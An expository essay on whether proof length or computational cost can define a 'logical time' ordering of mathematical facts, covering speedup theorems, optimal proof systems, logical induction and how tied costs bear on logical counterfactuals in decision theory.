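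Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, gives a sequence of formulas whose proofs grow linearly if they may use cuts, which act as lemmas. Without cuts, the proofs grow faster than any exponential tower of fixed height. The formula with index 6 has a proof with cuts of 253 lines (sequents), but in resolution, which has no such lemmas, it needs at least 10^19,200 lines (clauses). A theorem that takes about a million lines in either system therefore comes after this formula when ordered by the length of proofs with cuts, and long before it when ordered by the length of resolution proofs.

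Proof length still depends on the proof system when lemmas are forbidden. Baaz and Lolić (2024), in *Epsilon Calculus Provides Shorter Cut-Free Proofs*, compare the ordinary sequent calculus with a version that uses epsilon terms, which are expressions that name an object with a given property if there is one. Cut-free proofs, which use no lemmas, can be shorter in the epsilon version by more than any fixed stack of exponentials. Allowing lemmas because mathematicians use them constantly would make the cost order depend on how people reason, when it was supposed to depend only on the facts.

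### The search for a best system

If there were a best possible proof system, its proof lengths could serve as a common reference. Krajíček and Pudlák asked in 1989 whether propositional logic has one. They call a proof system optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system, and p-optimal if a polynomial-time program can also translate the other system's proofs into it. The lengths of shortest proofs in any two optimal systems would be the same up to a polynomial.

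Nobody knows whether an optimal proof system exists. *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, June 2026) lists the question among the main open problems of the field and reports the conjecture that there is none. Proving this conjecture would also show that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the corresponding class for "no". If the two classes were equal, some proof system would have polynomial-size proofs of all tautologies, and that system would be optimal.

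Recent work shows why standard methods have not settled the question. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers a certain kind of question in a single step, and many proofs in complexity theory remain valid whatever oracle programs can use. Egidy and Glaßer (2024), in *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find*, constructed an oracle relative to which tautologies have no optimal proof system. Egidy (2026), in *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*, constructed one relative to which they have a p-optimal proof system. Relative to both oracles, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that extends NP and coNP, is infinite, as most complexity theorists believe it to be without an oracle. So a proof that works for every oracle cannot settle the question, even if it assumes an infinite hierarchy. A footnote in *A Proposed Characterization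 of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) withdraws an earlier version's claim to have resolved whether a p-optimal system exists.

An optimal proof system exists if it may receive one bit of outside help for each length of proof. Egidy's paper on SPARSE-relativization describes the construction, which is due to Cook and Krajíček. A proof names a program *f* and supplies an input of length *n*. The helping bit is 1 if *f* outputs only tautologies on inputs of that length. If the bit is 1, the system runs *f* on the input and accepts its output. The difficulty in combining all possible proof systems into one is therefore telling which of them are sound.

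Krajíček and Pudlák also connected the question to formulas like σ_*n*. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* reports that they proved no optimal system exists if and only if, for every theory S, there is some consistent theory with finitely many axioms whose consistency up to length *n* has no short proofs in S. According to *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026), a different family of such statements may be hard for each system, so no single family has to be hard for all of them.

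If there is no optimal proof system for tautologies, there might be a program that takes any such system and returns another that the first cannot simulate. Such a program would improve on whatever system people chose as their reference. Egidy's paper on jump operators constructs an oracle relative to which there is neither an optimal system nor such a program. So proofs that work for every oracle cannot show that the program exists whenever there is no optimal system.

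Even an optimal proof system would not fix the order of individual tautologies. Its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any rival system, but the polynomial can differ for each rival and its constants can be of any size. Adding a single tautology as an axiom changes proof lengths by at most a constant, so optimality permits it, but this may reverse the order of two particular tautologies. Optimality, like running time in complexity theory, describes growth along an infinite family rather than individual facts. It also applies only to tautologies, and most facts about programs are not tautologies.

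### Requiring a margin

The best reply to these objections is to call one fact earlier than another only if it takes much less computation or has a much shorter proof. The version below is derived from the definition of simulation and is not a published proposal.

Suppose that two proof systems, P and Q, settle the same facts, and that each distorts the other's costs by at most an increasing function *g* on the positive whole numbers. In other words, a fact that costs *n* in either system costs at most *g*(*n*) in the other. Let facts A and B cost *a* and *b* in P, and *a′* and *b′* in Q. Then A costs less than B in both systems whenever

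*g*(*g*(*a*)) < *b*.

This is immediate for P, because an increasing function on the positive whole numbers never falls below its argument, so *a* ≤ *g*(*g*(*a*)). For Q, suppose that *b′* ≤ *a′*. Since *a′* ≤ *g*(*a*), it follows that *b′* ≤ *g*(*a*). Translating B's proof back into P gives *b* ≤ *g*(*b′*) ≤ *g*(*g*(*a*)), which contradicts the assumption.

For example, let *g*(*n*) = *n*², so that *g*(*g*(10)) = 10,000. If A takes 10 steps in P and B takes 20,000, then in Q A takes at most 100 steps and B takes at least 142, since 141² is 19,881, so A still comes before B. If B takes 5,000 steps in P, it may take as few as 71 in Q while A takes 100, so the order may reverse.

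The two versions of the toy arithmetic meet this condition if we count symbols. Under either set of rules, a sum whose two numbers total *s* takes at least 2*s* + 4 symbols and at most (*s* + 1)(*s* + 4), which is less than the square of 2*s* + 4. The fact 100 + 1 = 101 takes 310 symbols under the original rules and 10,606 under the new ones, and these figures are reversed for 1 + 100 = 101. The margin leaves these two facts unordered, as it should, because 10,606 is far less than 310⁴, which is over nine billion. It puts 1 + 1 = 2 before 100 + 200 = 300 because the first takes 13 symbols and the second takes 61,204 under the original rules, which is more than 13⁴, or 28,561.

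If we count steps instead, no *g* works even for this simple arithmetic. The fact *m* + 0 = *m* takes one step under the original rules and *m* + 1 steps under the new ones, so *g*(1) would have to be larger than every number.

Write *h*(*n*) for *g*(*g*(*n*)), and A ≺ B when *h*(*a*) < *b*. This relation is a partial order. No fact comes before itself, because *h*(*a*) is at least *a*. And if A ≺ B and B ≺ C, where C costs *c*, then

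*h*(*a*) < *b* ≤ *h*(*b*) < *c*,

so A ≺ C. More specifically, it is an interval order. If we give each fact the interval that runs from its cost *n* to *h*(*n*), then A ≺ B exactly when A's interval ends before B's begins.

People who use P and people who use Q may still disagree about which pairs have a wide enough margin to order. For example, costs of 10 and 20,000 in P may become 100 and 142 in Q, which are too close to order. But the two groups will never order a pair in opposite ways, because when the margin is wide enough in one system, the fact with the lower cost there also has the lower cost in the other.

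### What the margin gives up

Most pairs of facts become unordered. With *g*(*n*) = *n*², a chain of facts that starts at a cost of 10 must continue with costs above 10⁴, 10¹⁶, 10⁶⁴ and 10²⁵⁶. The proof of the fifth fact has more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe.

Two facts that the margin leaves unordered cannot be treated as simultaneous, because being unordered is not transitive. Costs of 10 and 5,000 are too close to order, and so are 5,000 and 20,000, but 10 comes before 20,000. The margin also removes the order between some facts where one depends on the other. The toy derivation of 6288 + 1048 passes through 6288 + 1047, but the two sums cost nearly the same, so the margin order does not put the smaller sum first. Lamport's Clock Condition, applied to structural dependence, therefore fails for the margin order even in a case where the plain cost order satisfies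 it.

An interval order also cannot keep two chains of facts separate. Suppose that A ≺ B and C ≺ D, and that the two pairs are unrelated. If *b* ≤ *d*, then *h*(*a*) < *b* ≤ *d*, so A ≺ D. If *b* > *d*, then *h*(*c*) < *d* < *b*, so C ≺ B. Either way, the order relates two unrelated facts. Lamport's "happened before" relation avoids this, because two processes that never exchange messages can each have their own sequence of events, with no order between the two sequences.

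We could avoid this dependence on the choice of system by putting A before B only when A costs less in every system on an agreed list. If the list contains the two sets of addition rules and we count steps, *m* + *n* comes before *p* + *q* when *m* < *p* and *n* < *q*. So 1 + 100 comes before 2 + 101, and 100 + 1 comes before 101 + 2, but neither sum in the first pair comes before or after either sum in the second. This order is the same for everyone who accepts the list, but adding a system can only remove comparisons. Suppose we count lines, and the list includes, for every theorem of PA, a version of PA with that theorem as an extra axiom. Then no theorem of PA comes before another, because each has a one-line proof in some system on the list and no proof is shorter than one line.

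In practice, the margin is also hard to establish. To show that A ≺ B, one must rule out every proof of B of cost at most *h*(*a*). Checking them all is infeasible unless *h*(*a*) is very small, and general theorems offer little help. Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov observe in *Efficient Adversaries* (2026) that the known lower bounds on the length of propositional proofs apply only to very weak systems. In a Frege system, one can show that a tautology has a short proof by writing one out, but nobody has a general method for showing that a tautology has no short proof.

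How much of the order stays the same depends on *g*, and *g* depends on which systems count as harmless variants of one another. Between Frege systems with the same connectives, *g* can be a constant multiple of *n* if we count lines. Between systems with and without lemmas, *g* has to grow roughly like the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536. If *g* were exactly that sequence, a fact whose shortest proof has length 5 would come safely before another only if the other's shortest proof had length greater than a stack of 65,535 twos, each the exponent of the one below. If the variants include systems with stronger axioms, no computable *g* is large enough.

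## Stronger axioms and unbounded shortening of proofs

Adding a theorem of PA to its axioms shortens other proofs by at most a fixed number of symbols. If we instead add a statement that PA cannot prove, then for any computable function f, some theorem of PA has a proof of some length n in the new system, but its shortest proof in PA is longer than f(n).

Kurt Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. He compared a series of theories starting with PA, which quantifies only over numbers. Second-order arithmetic also quantifies over sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. He claimed that no computable function bounds the number of lines a theorem's proof needs at one level in terms of the number it needs at the next level. According to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), Gödel never provided a proof. Andrzej Mostowski proved the claim in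 1952 with length measured in symbols instead of lines. Rohit Parikh and Jan Krajíček later proved it for lines, but only for languages whose function symbols take a single argument, which excludes + and ×.

Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's theorem for length counted in lines, with + and × in the language. He found sentences that can all be proved within some fixed number *k* of lines at the higher level, but no fixed number of lines is enough for all of them at the lower level. This means that no function, computable or not, bounds the shortening.

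### Why no computable bound exists

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that almost any new axiom shortens proofs this much if we count symbols. Let T be a theory whose axioms a program can recognise, let A be a sentence, and write ‖φ‖_T for the length of the shortest proof of φ in T. Suppose that T + ¬A is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell, for every sentence, whether T + ¬A proves it. Then no computable function *f* satisfies

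‖φ‖_T ≤ *f*(‖φ‖_(T+A))

for every theorem φ of T.

Pudlak gives the proof in a few lines. He supposes that such an *f* exists and uses it to decide T + ¬A. We can assume that *f* never decreases, since otherwise we could replace *f*(*n*) with the largest of *f*(1), …, *f*(*n*).

1. Take any sentence X. T + ¬A proves X exactly when T proves "A or X".
2. In T + A, the sentence "A or X" always has a proof of three lines: the axiom A, the logical axiom "A implies (A or X)", and the conclusion "A or X". Let *b* be the number of symbols in these three lines, which we can count without knowing whether T proves anything about X.
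3. If T proves "A or X", then by assumption it has a proof of at most *f*(*b*) symbols.
4. So we compute *f*(*b*) and check every string of up to that length. If one of them is a T-proof of "A or X", then T + ¬A proves X. If none is, then T + ¬A does not prove X.

This procedure always halts with the right answer, which contradicts the assumption that T + ¬A is undecidable.

The assumption holds whenever T contains Robinson arithmetic, a weak part of PA with no induction axiom, and does not prove A. In that case T + ¬A is consistent, and every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic is undecidable. So adding any axiom that PA cannot prove shortens the proofs of some PA theorems beyond any given computable bound. For each computable *f* this happens to infinitely many theorems, because if there were only finitely many, we could cover them by raising *f* at finitely many points.

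If T is decidable, however, the shortening has a computable bound. A program can go through all sentences of up to *n* symbols, pick out the ones that T proves, and find the shortest proof of each. Let *f*(*n*) be the length of the longest of these proofs. A theorem of T with a proof of *n* symbols in T + A is itself at most *n* symbols long, so its shortest proof in T has at most *f*(*n*) symbols.

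The theorems that step 2 shortens are artificial. If A is the statement that PA is consistent, they have the form "PA is consistent, or X", which is equivalent to "if PA is inconsistent, then X". A proof in PA has to derive X from the assumption that PA is inconsistent, while a proof in the stronger theory only needs the axiom A, which contradicts that assumption.

### A family with known costs

Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák found a more informative example. Let Con_T(*n*) be the sentence that no string of at most *n* symbols is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. With *n* written in binary, this sentence has about log *n* symbols, plus a constant. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it can prove each of these sentences by checking finitely many strings. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a theory cannot prove Con_T, the sentence that no string of any length is a proof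 of 0 = 1 in T.

Friedman in 1979 and Pudlak in 1986 showed that for some fixed ε > 0, every proof of Con_T(*n*) in T has more than *n*^ε symbols. Buss sketches the argument. For a small number δ, let φ be a sentence stating that φ has no T-proof of at most *n*^δ symbols. If φ had such a proof, checking it within T would refute φ in at most about *n*^(δ*k*) symbols, for some constant *k*. If δ is small enough, the proof and the refutation together would give a contradiction in fewer than *n* symbols. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T has a short proof that Con_T(*n*) implies φ. Since T is consistent, φ has no proof of at most *n*^δ symbols. A proof of Con_T(*n*) much shorter than that would give φ such a proof, so Con_T(*n*) has no proof that short.

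Pudlak also showed that for PA, set theory and many other theories, T has a proof of Con_T(*n*) whose length is polynomial in *n*, whereas checking all strings of *n* symbols would take exponentially many steps. T cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for formulas up to a given complexity. The argument in T uses these definitions to show, for lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n*, that a proof of that length contains only true formulas, which rules out 0 = 1. For one version of the logical rules, Pudlak narrowed the length of the shortest proof to between constant multiples of *n*/(log *n*)² and *n*.

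In T + Con_T, a proof only has to substitute *n* into the general statement, which takes a number of symbols proportional to log *n*. For *n* = 10¹⁰⁰, log *n* is about 332, while *n*/(log *n*)² is about 10⁹⁵. The actual lengths differ from these figures by constant factors.

Replacing *n* with a fast-growing function of *n* widens the gap. Pudlak shows that if T can prove that *f* has a value for every *n*, and *f* satisfies some technical conditions, then a proof of Con_T(*f*(*n*)) needs at least *f*(*n*)^δ symbols in T, for some δ > 0, but only a constant multiple of log *n* symbols in T + Con_T. For example, *f*(*n*) could be an exponential tower of *n* twos.

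Even within the single theory T, these sentences produce an odd ordering. T can prove in about log *n* symbols that Con_T(*f*(*n*)) has a T-proof. The proof in T is by cases, since an inconsistent T proves everything and a consistent T can prove the sentence by checking all the strings. So when facts are ordered by the length of their shortest T-proofs, the fact that Con_T(*f*(*n*)) has a proof comes long before Con_T(*f*(*n*)) itself.

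### Facts that change places

When added axioms make a theorem's shortest proof much shorter, the theorem moves ahead of facts whose shortest proofs stay the same length. Suppose that the shortest proof of Con_PA(10¹⁰⁰) has 10,000 symbols in PA + Con_PA. In PA, it has something like 10⁹⁵ symbols. A tautology of the form "B implies B" that is 10,001 symbols long is an axiom in Pudlak's system, so its shortest proof has exactly 10,001 symbols in either theory. The consistency statement therefore comes before the tautology in PA + Con_PA but after it in PA.

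Requiring a margin does not prevent this, whatever computable function *h* sets the margin. Given a theorem that costs *m* in T + A, take a tautology of this form slightly longer than *h*(*m*), so that the theorem comes first in T + A by the required margin. By the result of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, we can choose the theorem so that its cost in T is greater than *h* of the tautology's length, which puts the tautology first in T by the required margin. Both theories prove both statements, but they put them in opposite orders.

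### General laws and their instances

Stronger axioms can also change whether a general law comes before or after its instances in the ordering. For example, the two rules for addition do not prove on their own that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for all numbers *x* and *y*, but PA proves it by induction. Let K be the number of symbols in the shortest PA proof of this law.

Let N be 2^(2^100), a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, and consider the instance N + 1 = 1 + N. (PA has no symbol for exponents, but adding one with its defining rules doesn't change what PA proves about addition and multiplication.) Working out 1 + N by the two rules for addition takes N + 1 steps, which nobody could carry out. Substituting N for *x* and 1 for *y* in the general law takes only four extra lines, so the proof of the instance has at most K symbols plus a small multiple of the length of the law and the instance.

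Replacing N with a stack of more than K twos gives an instance that certainly costs more than the law, because the instance has more than K symbols and its proof must be at least as long. The general law therefore comes before every instance of more than K symbols, which means all but finitely many of them. In this cost order, the law's past contains a few short instances, such as 0 + 0 = 0 + 0, and its future contains the rest.

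This arrangement also depends on the axioms. Con_PA is a general law whose instances are Con_PA(1), Con_PA(2) and so on. PA proves every instance but not the law, so in PA the law has infinite proof length and comes after all of them. In PA + Con_PA the law is an axiom and comes before all but finitely many of its instances. The instances and their truth values are the same in both theories.

If we count lines, adding the law as an axiom gives every instance a proof of the same small number of lines. Whether PA could prove every instance in a fixed number of lines without proving the law is an open question. Georg Kreisel conjectured that it could not. As Cavagnetto states the conjecture in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, if some fixed number of steps is enough for PA to prove each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, with plain numerals, then PA proves that A(*x*) holds for all *x*.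 Pudlak credits Matthias Baaz with noticing that if the conjecture holds for a theory, and the theory proves each instance of a law but not the law itself, then no fixed number of lines is enough to prove every instance until the law is added as an axiom.

### Blum's speedup theorem

Computations also have a speedup theorem, which Manuel Blum published in 1967. Let *r* be any computable function, however fast it grows, such as *r*(*t*) = 2^*t*. Blum proved that there is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each number *n*, with the following property. For every program that answers all the questions, there is a second program that also answers them all, and if the second takes *t*(*n*) steps on question *n*, the first takes at least *r*(*t*(*n*)) steps, for all but finitely many *n*.

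With *r*(*t*) = 2^*t*, for any program that takes 2^1,000 steps on a typical question, there is another that takes at most 1,000. That program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. Such a family therefore has no fastest program, not even up to a polynomial factor.

A single fact still has a definite minimum computing time, since the fastest program for any one question prints a stored answer. The chain of improvements also cannot continue forever on one question. If each program took at most the logarithm of its predecessor's time on question 57, the time would fall below one step after finitely many improvements, so question 57 must be an exception for some of the programs in the chain.

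Blum's theorem undermines one way of assigning computational costs, which is to measure each question in a family by the time the best program for that family takes to answer it. Blum's families have no best program. For any program that answers the questions, another answers all but finitely many of them much faster, and so places them much earlier in logical time. Unlike a change of axioms, switching programs doesn't change what counts as a proof or which statements are provable.

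### Fixing one theory

One could choose a single theory, with a particular list of axioms, and order facts by the length of their shortest proofs in it. Every fact that the theory settles then has a definite place, but if the order is supposed to show which facts can influence which, the choice of theory needs a reason.

PA's status as the standard theory of the natural numbers is a weak reason for basing the order on it. Anyone who treats the theorems of PA as facts already has grounds to accept Con_PA, since a theory whose theorems are all true cannot prove 0 = 1. Adding Con_PA to PA gives a stronger theory, whose consistency can be accepted on the same grounds, and each such step changes the order. Pudlak raises a similar worry about ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Even if someone showed that P ≠ NP has no proof of practical length in ZF, adding the plausible axiom that ZF is consistent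 might make a short proof possible.

The case for a weak theory is better. Robinson arithmetic is strong enough to prove the output of every program that halts, and most facts of interest in decision theory are outputs of programs. But it cannot prove that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for all *x* and *y*, so this law would have infinite cost and come after every such output. An agent who knows the law and uses it to predict a program could not treat it as part of her logical past.

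We cannot go to the other extreme and choose the strongest theory, because extensions of PA can conflict. Suppose that PA neither proves nor refutes A. The earlier procedure for deciding T + ¬A still works if it searches for proofs of "A or X" in T + ¬A instead of in T. So for theorems of PA, no computable function bounds proof length in PA + ¬A in terms of proof length in PA + A. The same holds with A and ¬A exchanged. Each theory therefore has much shorter proofs of some theorems than the other does, so even a false axiom can greatly shorten proofs of true statements. Taking every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom would avoid the conflict, but each truth would then be its own proof. Ordering by proof length would rank true sentences by their own length, and no program could recognise the axioms.

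Two theories can prove the same statements about sets and still order some of them differently by proof length. For example, Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZF, here including the axiom of choice, by allowing classes as well as sets, but it proves exactly the same statements about sets. Let 2_*n* be an exponential tower of *n* twos. Pudlak shows that GB proves Con_ZF(2_*n*) in a number of symbols polynomial in *n*, while ZF needs at least a fixed power of 2_*n*.

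The least arbitrary choice may be the theory that an agent or predictor reasons with, but the resulting order of facts describes that reasoner and may not suit another.

### Proof length and logical strength

Demski accepts that the length of a proof depends on the theory, and gives logical time two dimensions, proof length and logical strength. A reasoner is later in the first dimension if it can consult longer proofs, and later in the second if its logic is stronger. He introduced the idea while discussing predictors that reason with stronger axioms than the agents they predict.

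In this picture a fact's position depends on the theory. If each theory in a series adds axioms to the one before, the length of a fact's shortest proof can only fall or stay the same along the series. The shortest proof of Con_PA(10¹⁰⁰) might have length 10⁹⁵ in PA and 10,000 in PA + Con_PA, while that of the tautology has length 10,001 in both, so neither fact is earlier in both theories. This describes the situation accurately, but an agent who needs to know which of the two facts to hold fixed gets no answer unless she also specifies a logical strength.

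Demski argues that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, makes computing time and logical strength more or less the same dimension, because it "eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would predict".

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner who assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. A deductive process runs alongside the reasoner and provides a growing list of proved theorems. In the paper's main example, the list on day *n* consists of all theorems of PA with proofs of at most *n* characters. This is Demski's proof clock with one day for each additional character.

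The reasoner's probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and on day *n* anyone can buy or sell shares at the price P_*n*(φ). Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader who buys one share a day risks only a limited amount before the theorem appears on the list, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. More generally, a trader exploits the market if the possible values of the trader's holdings, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The possible values on a given day are those under every assignment of truth values that the list has not yet ruled out. The market is a logical inductor if it cannot be exploited by any trader whose strategy for day *n* can be computed in time polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for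 every deductive process.

Provability induction is the result that bears most directly on Demski's claim. Let φ_1, φ_2, … be theorems of PA such that a program can write down φ_*n* in time polynomial in *n*. Then P_*n*(φ_*n*) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If the price of φ_*n* fell below 0.99 on day *n* for infinitely many *n*, a trader could buy a share on one such day, wait for the proof to appear, collect at least a cent of profit, and start again, so her total profit would grow without limit.

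The sentences Con_PA(2^*n*) meet this condition, because writing one down takes little more than writing 2^*n* in binary. Their shortest PA-proofs grow exponentially with *n*, but for large enough *n*, a logical inductor over PA gives Con_PA(2^*n*) a probability near 1 by day *n*. The same is true if a much faster-growing computable function replaces 2^*n*, since the sentence need only contain a definition of the function, not its value. On families like these, the inductor quickly becomes confident without the extra axiom that gives PA + Con_PA short proofs.

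Provability induction also yields a more general version of Demski's claim. Let S be any consistent theory that extends PA. Call a sentence bounded if every quantifier in it has a stated upper limit, so that a finite calculation can settle it. S proves no false bounded sentence, since PA would refute it and S contains PA. Arrange all strings in order of length. If the *n*th string is an S-proof of a bounded sentence, let φ_*n* be that sentence, and otherwise let φ_*n* be 0 = 0. The *n*th string has about log *n* symbols, so a program can compute φ_*n* quickly. Every φ_*n* is true and bounded, so PA proves it.

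With an alphabet of 20 symbols, a sentence that has an S-proof of *ℓ* symbols appears in this sequence by about day 20^*ℓ*. For all but finitely many such sentences, a logical inductor over PA gives a probability above 0.99 by then, and *Logical Induction* also proves that such confidence eventually persists. To this extent, enough computing time makes up for weaker axioms, but the guaranteed time grows exponentially with the length of the S-proof. An S-proof of 10,000 symbols guarantees confidence only by day 20^10,000, long after a PA-proof of 10⁹⁵ characters would have appeared on the list. The guarantee helps only if S shortens the proof more than exponentially, or if the sentence belongs to a family that is easier to list.

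The merger also fails for sentences that PA cannot settle. *Logical Induction* proves that the probability of such a sentence has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor over PA assigns high probability to Con_PA(2^*n*) by day *n* for all large *n*, but its probability for Con_PA, which is an axiom in the stronger theory, does not approach 1. It could not match every stronger theory, since PA + Con_PA proves this sentence and PA + ¬Con_PA refutes it. The inductor's probabilities conditional on Con_PA do form a logical inductor over PA + Con_PA, but choosing what to condition on amounts to choosing a logical strength again.

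Demski acknowledges that an inductor's early predictions can be wrong and compares this risk with the risk that a stronger logic is inconsistent. A more serious difficulty for an ordering of facts is that these theorems describe infinite sequences and give no bound on how long the probabilities take to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm has poor convergence bounds and is impractical.

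The theorems don't guarantee what probability a logical inductor gives a single fact on any particular day. A trader exploits a market only by making unlimited profits, so a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. One inductor over PA might give Con_PA(10¹⁰⁰) a probability of 0.99 on day 400, while another gives it 0.01 until day 10⁵⁰. Two logical inductors over PA can therefore come to assign high probability to the same two facts in opposite orders.

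## Facts of equal cost and the move to a reasoner's own clock

Sam Eisenstat finds it absurd that 417 × 596 = 248532 should come either before or after 251 × 622 = 156122 in time. He had already refuted two attempts to use proof length as a basis for logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a logical fact were different. He refuted the first in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, and *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* acknowledges his counterexample to the second.

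A measure of computational cost does put the two products in order. If we give the toy arithmetic two rules for multiplication, x × 0 = 0 and x × S(y) = (x × y) + x, then working out *m* × *n* takes *mn* + 2*n* + 1 steps. The first product takes 249,725 steps and the second takes 157,367, so the second is earlier, mainly because it is a smaller number. With the written method taught in schools, each product takes nine single-digit multiplications, so they tie. Someone who notices that 622 contains the digit 2 twice can reuse a row and finish the second product sooner. Someone else may notice that 596 is 600 − 4, which leaves only 417 × 6 and 417 × 4 to work out.

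Eisenstat admits that part of his reaction is a feeling that the ordering is arbitrary, since even if one product did come first, nobody would have the tools to find out which. But he also thinks the existing tools are "the wrong shape" for building an ordering that works.

### Three readings of a tie

Whether calling the two products tied removes the absurdity depends on what a tie means. If tied facts are simultaneous, all the facts that cost 57 happen together, after all those that cost 56. Influence runs only from earlier facts to later ones, so neither of two tied facts can influence the other. If tied facts are merely unordered, their equal cost leaves open whether one can influence the other, and someone who knows on other grounds that one depends on the other can add this to the ordering. A further rule can also break the tie, as alphabetical order did in the theorem prover's list.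 Every fact then has its own place, but one tied fact may count as a possible influence on another merely because of how somebody spelled its proof.

These readings differ in what an agent should hold fixed when she asks what would follow if her output were different. Suppose her output ties with some fact F. If tied facts are simultaneous, she holds F fixed. If they are unordered, the ordering doesn't tell her how to treat F. With a tie-breaking rule, alphabetical order determines whether she holds F fixed or lets it vary.

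### How often facts tie

A simple counting argument, the pigeonhole principle, shows that ties are common enough to matter. Suppose that a million theorems have whole-number costs from 1 to 100. At least one cost must be shared by 10,000 or more theorems, because otherwise there would be fewer than a million in total. If the theorems are spread evenly, each one ties with 9,999 others, and about one pair in a hundred is a tie. Any uneven spread produces more tied pairs.

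More theorems share the same cost as the cost rises, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with their length. For example, Pudlak's axioms of the form "A implies A" have a cost equal to their length in symbols. If A is a row of 50 letters joined by "and", where each letter is either *p* or *q*, there are 2⁵⁰ possible rows, all of the same length, so more than 10¹⁵ theorems have the same cost.

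Other measures also produce ties. All 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers take nine single-digit multiplications on paper. If we count steps in the toy arithmetic, *m* + 1 takes two steps for every *m*, so infinitely many facts tie. Levin's measure uses only the logarithm of the running time, so it is coarser than a plain step count. We could make ties rarer by giving each symbol a different weight, say 1 for "and" and 1.37 for "or", but the order would then depend on weights that have nothing to do with the facts.

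### Equal cost without independence

Facts that tie in the ordering can still depend on each other. For example, a proof of 417 × 596 = 248532 becomes a proof of 248532 = 417 × 596 with a line or two added, and vice versa. The two facts therefore need proofs of nearly the same length in symbols, and exactly the same number of single-digit multiplications. Anyone who supposes either fact false must suppose the other false too, so each depends counterfactually on the other about as strongly as possible.

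Rewording a statement causes a related problem when proof length determines what is true in a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Induction* considers markets that bet on combinations of statements. In original logical induction, two equivalent combinations may have different prices, but they pay out the same amount. Traders can therefore buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, which removes the price difference over time. With counterfactuals based on proof length, the payout itself depends on how a set of possible worlds is written down, so trading cannot remove the difference.

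All statements that a theory can neither prove nor disprove have the same infinite cost. For example, if all theorems of PA are true, PA can neither prove nor disprove Con_PA or the statement that PA + Con_PA is consistent. PA proves that the second statement implies the first, because any contradiction derivable in PA is also derivable in PA + Con_PA. The cost order cannot represent this implication because both statements have infinite cost.

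A defender of the cost order might reply that tied facts are space-like separated, meaning that neither influences the other. This is true of structural dependence within shortest proofs. If a shortest proof of B contains A as an earlier line, the lines up to A form a proof of A that is shorter than the proof of B, so A costs less than B. Therefore, if two facts have equal cost, neither appears in a shortest proof of the other.

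The reply fails for counterfactual dependence, as the reworded product shows, and this matters in decision problems. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* includes a case where an agent can see that her opponent's source code is identical to her own. One could count the two moves as a single logical fact, because they are outputs of the same computation, and then nothing is tied. But if somebody renames the variables in the opponent's program, there are two programs that take equally many steps, and their outputs tie. An agent who treats ties as space-like separated would then hold her opponent's move fixed while she considers changing her own, whereas an agent who follows functional decision theory would let both moves change together.

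Most unrelated facts do not tie. If a person works out 417 × 596 by way of 417 × 6 = 2502, the smaller product takes less computation than the larger one. The fact that 251 × 622 = 156122 is unrelated to both, but it can tie with at most one of them. This is the same as Lamport's argument about *p*, *p′* and *q*.

### Gallagher's proof clock

Eisenstat made his remark in a discussion of a proposal by Jack Gallagher, who wanted to prevent circular influence between logical facts. Gallagher proposed a logical time in which influence can only move forward. Proof length seemed to him the most natural way to get one, and perhaps the only way, so he suggested treating a proof of length *k* as "a logical observation at time *k*".

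The proposal also needs a way to reason from a false supposition without deriving everything from it. Gallagher uses a technique he calls censoring, which forces a possibly inconsistent set of axioms to stay consistent. He starts with a function that takes a set of sentences and returns everything provable from them in one step. The censored function leaves out some of these results. In the simplest version, it leaves out any sentence whose negation is already in the set.

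A small example, which is not Gallagher's, shows how time enters. A prover starts with the axiom 0 ≠ 1 and the supposition that 3 = 4. It has two rules. From S(x) = S(y) it infers x = y, and from x ≠ y it infers S(x) ≠ S(y). It applies the rules in rounds, keeping the statements it already has.

- In round 1, it infers 2 = 3 from the supposition and 1 ≠ 2 from the axiom. Neither contradicts anything in the set, so it adds both.
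- In round 2, it could infer 1 = 2, but 1 ≠ 2 is already in the set. It could also infer 2 ≠ 3, but 2 = 3 is already there. It leaves out both sentences, and nothing further follows.

If 3 were equal to 4, then 2 would equal 3, but 1 would still differ from 2. The supposition changes other facts only until it reaches one that the prover proved earlier, and leaving earlier facts unchanged is what we want from logical time.

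The method fails when the prover infers a sentence and its negation in the same round. Suppose instead that 2 = 3. In round 1 the prover infers 1 = 2 from the supposition and 1 ≠ 2 from the axiom. Neither sentence's negation was in the set when the round began, so the prover adds both, and the set now contains a contradiction. We could add a rule that drops both sentences, or one that keeps whichever comes first alphabetically. The rule we choose then determines whether 1 would equal 2 if 2 equalled 3.

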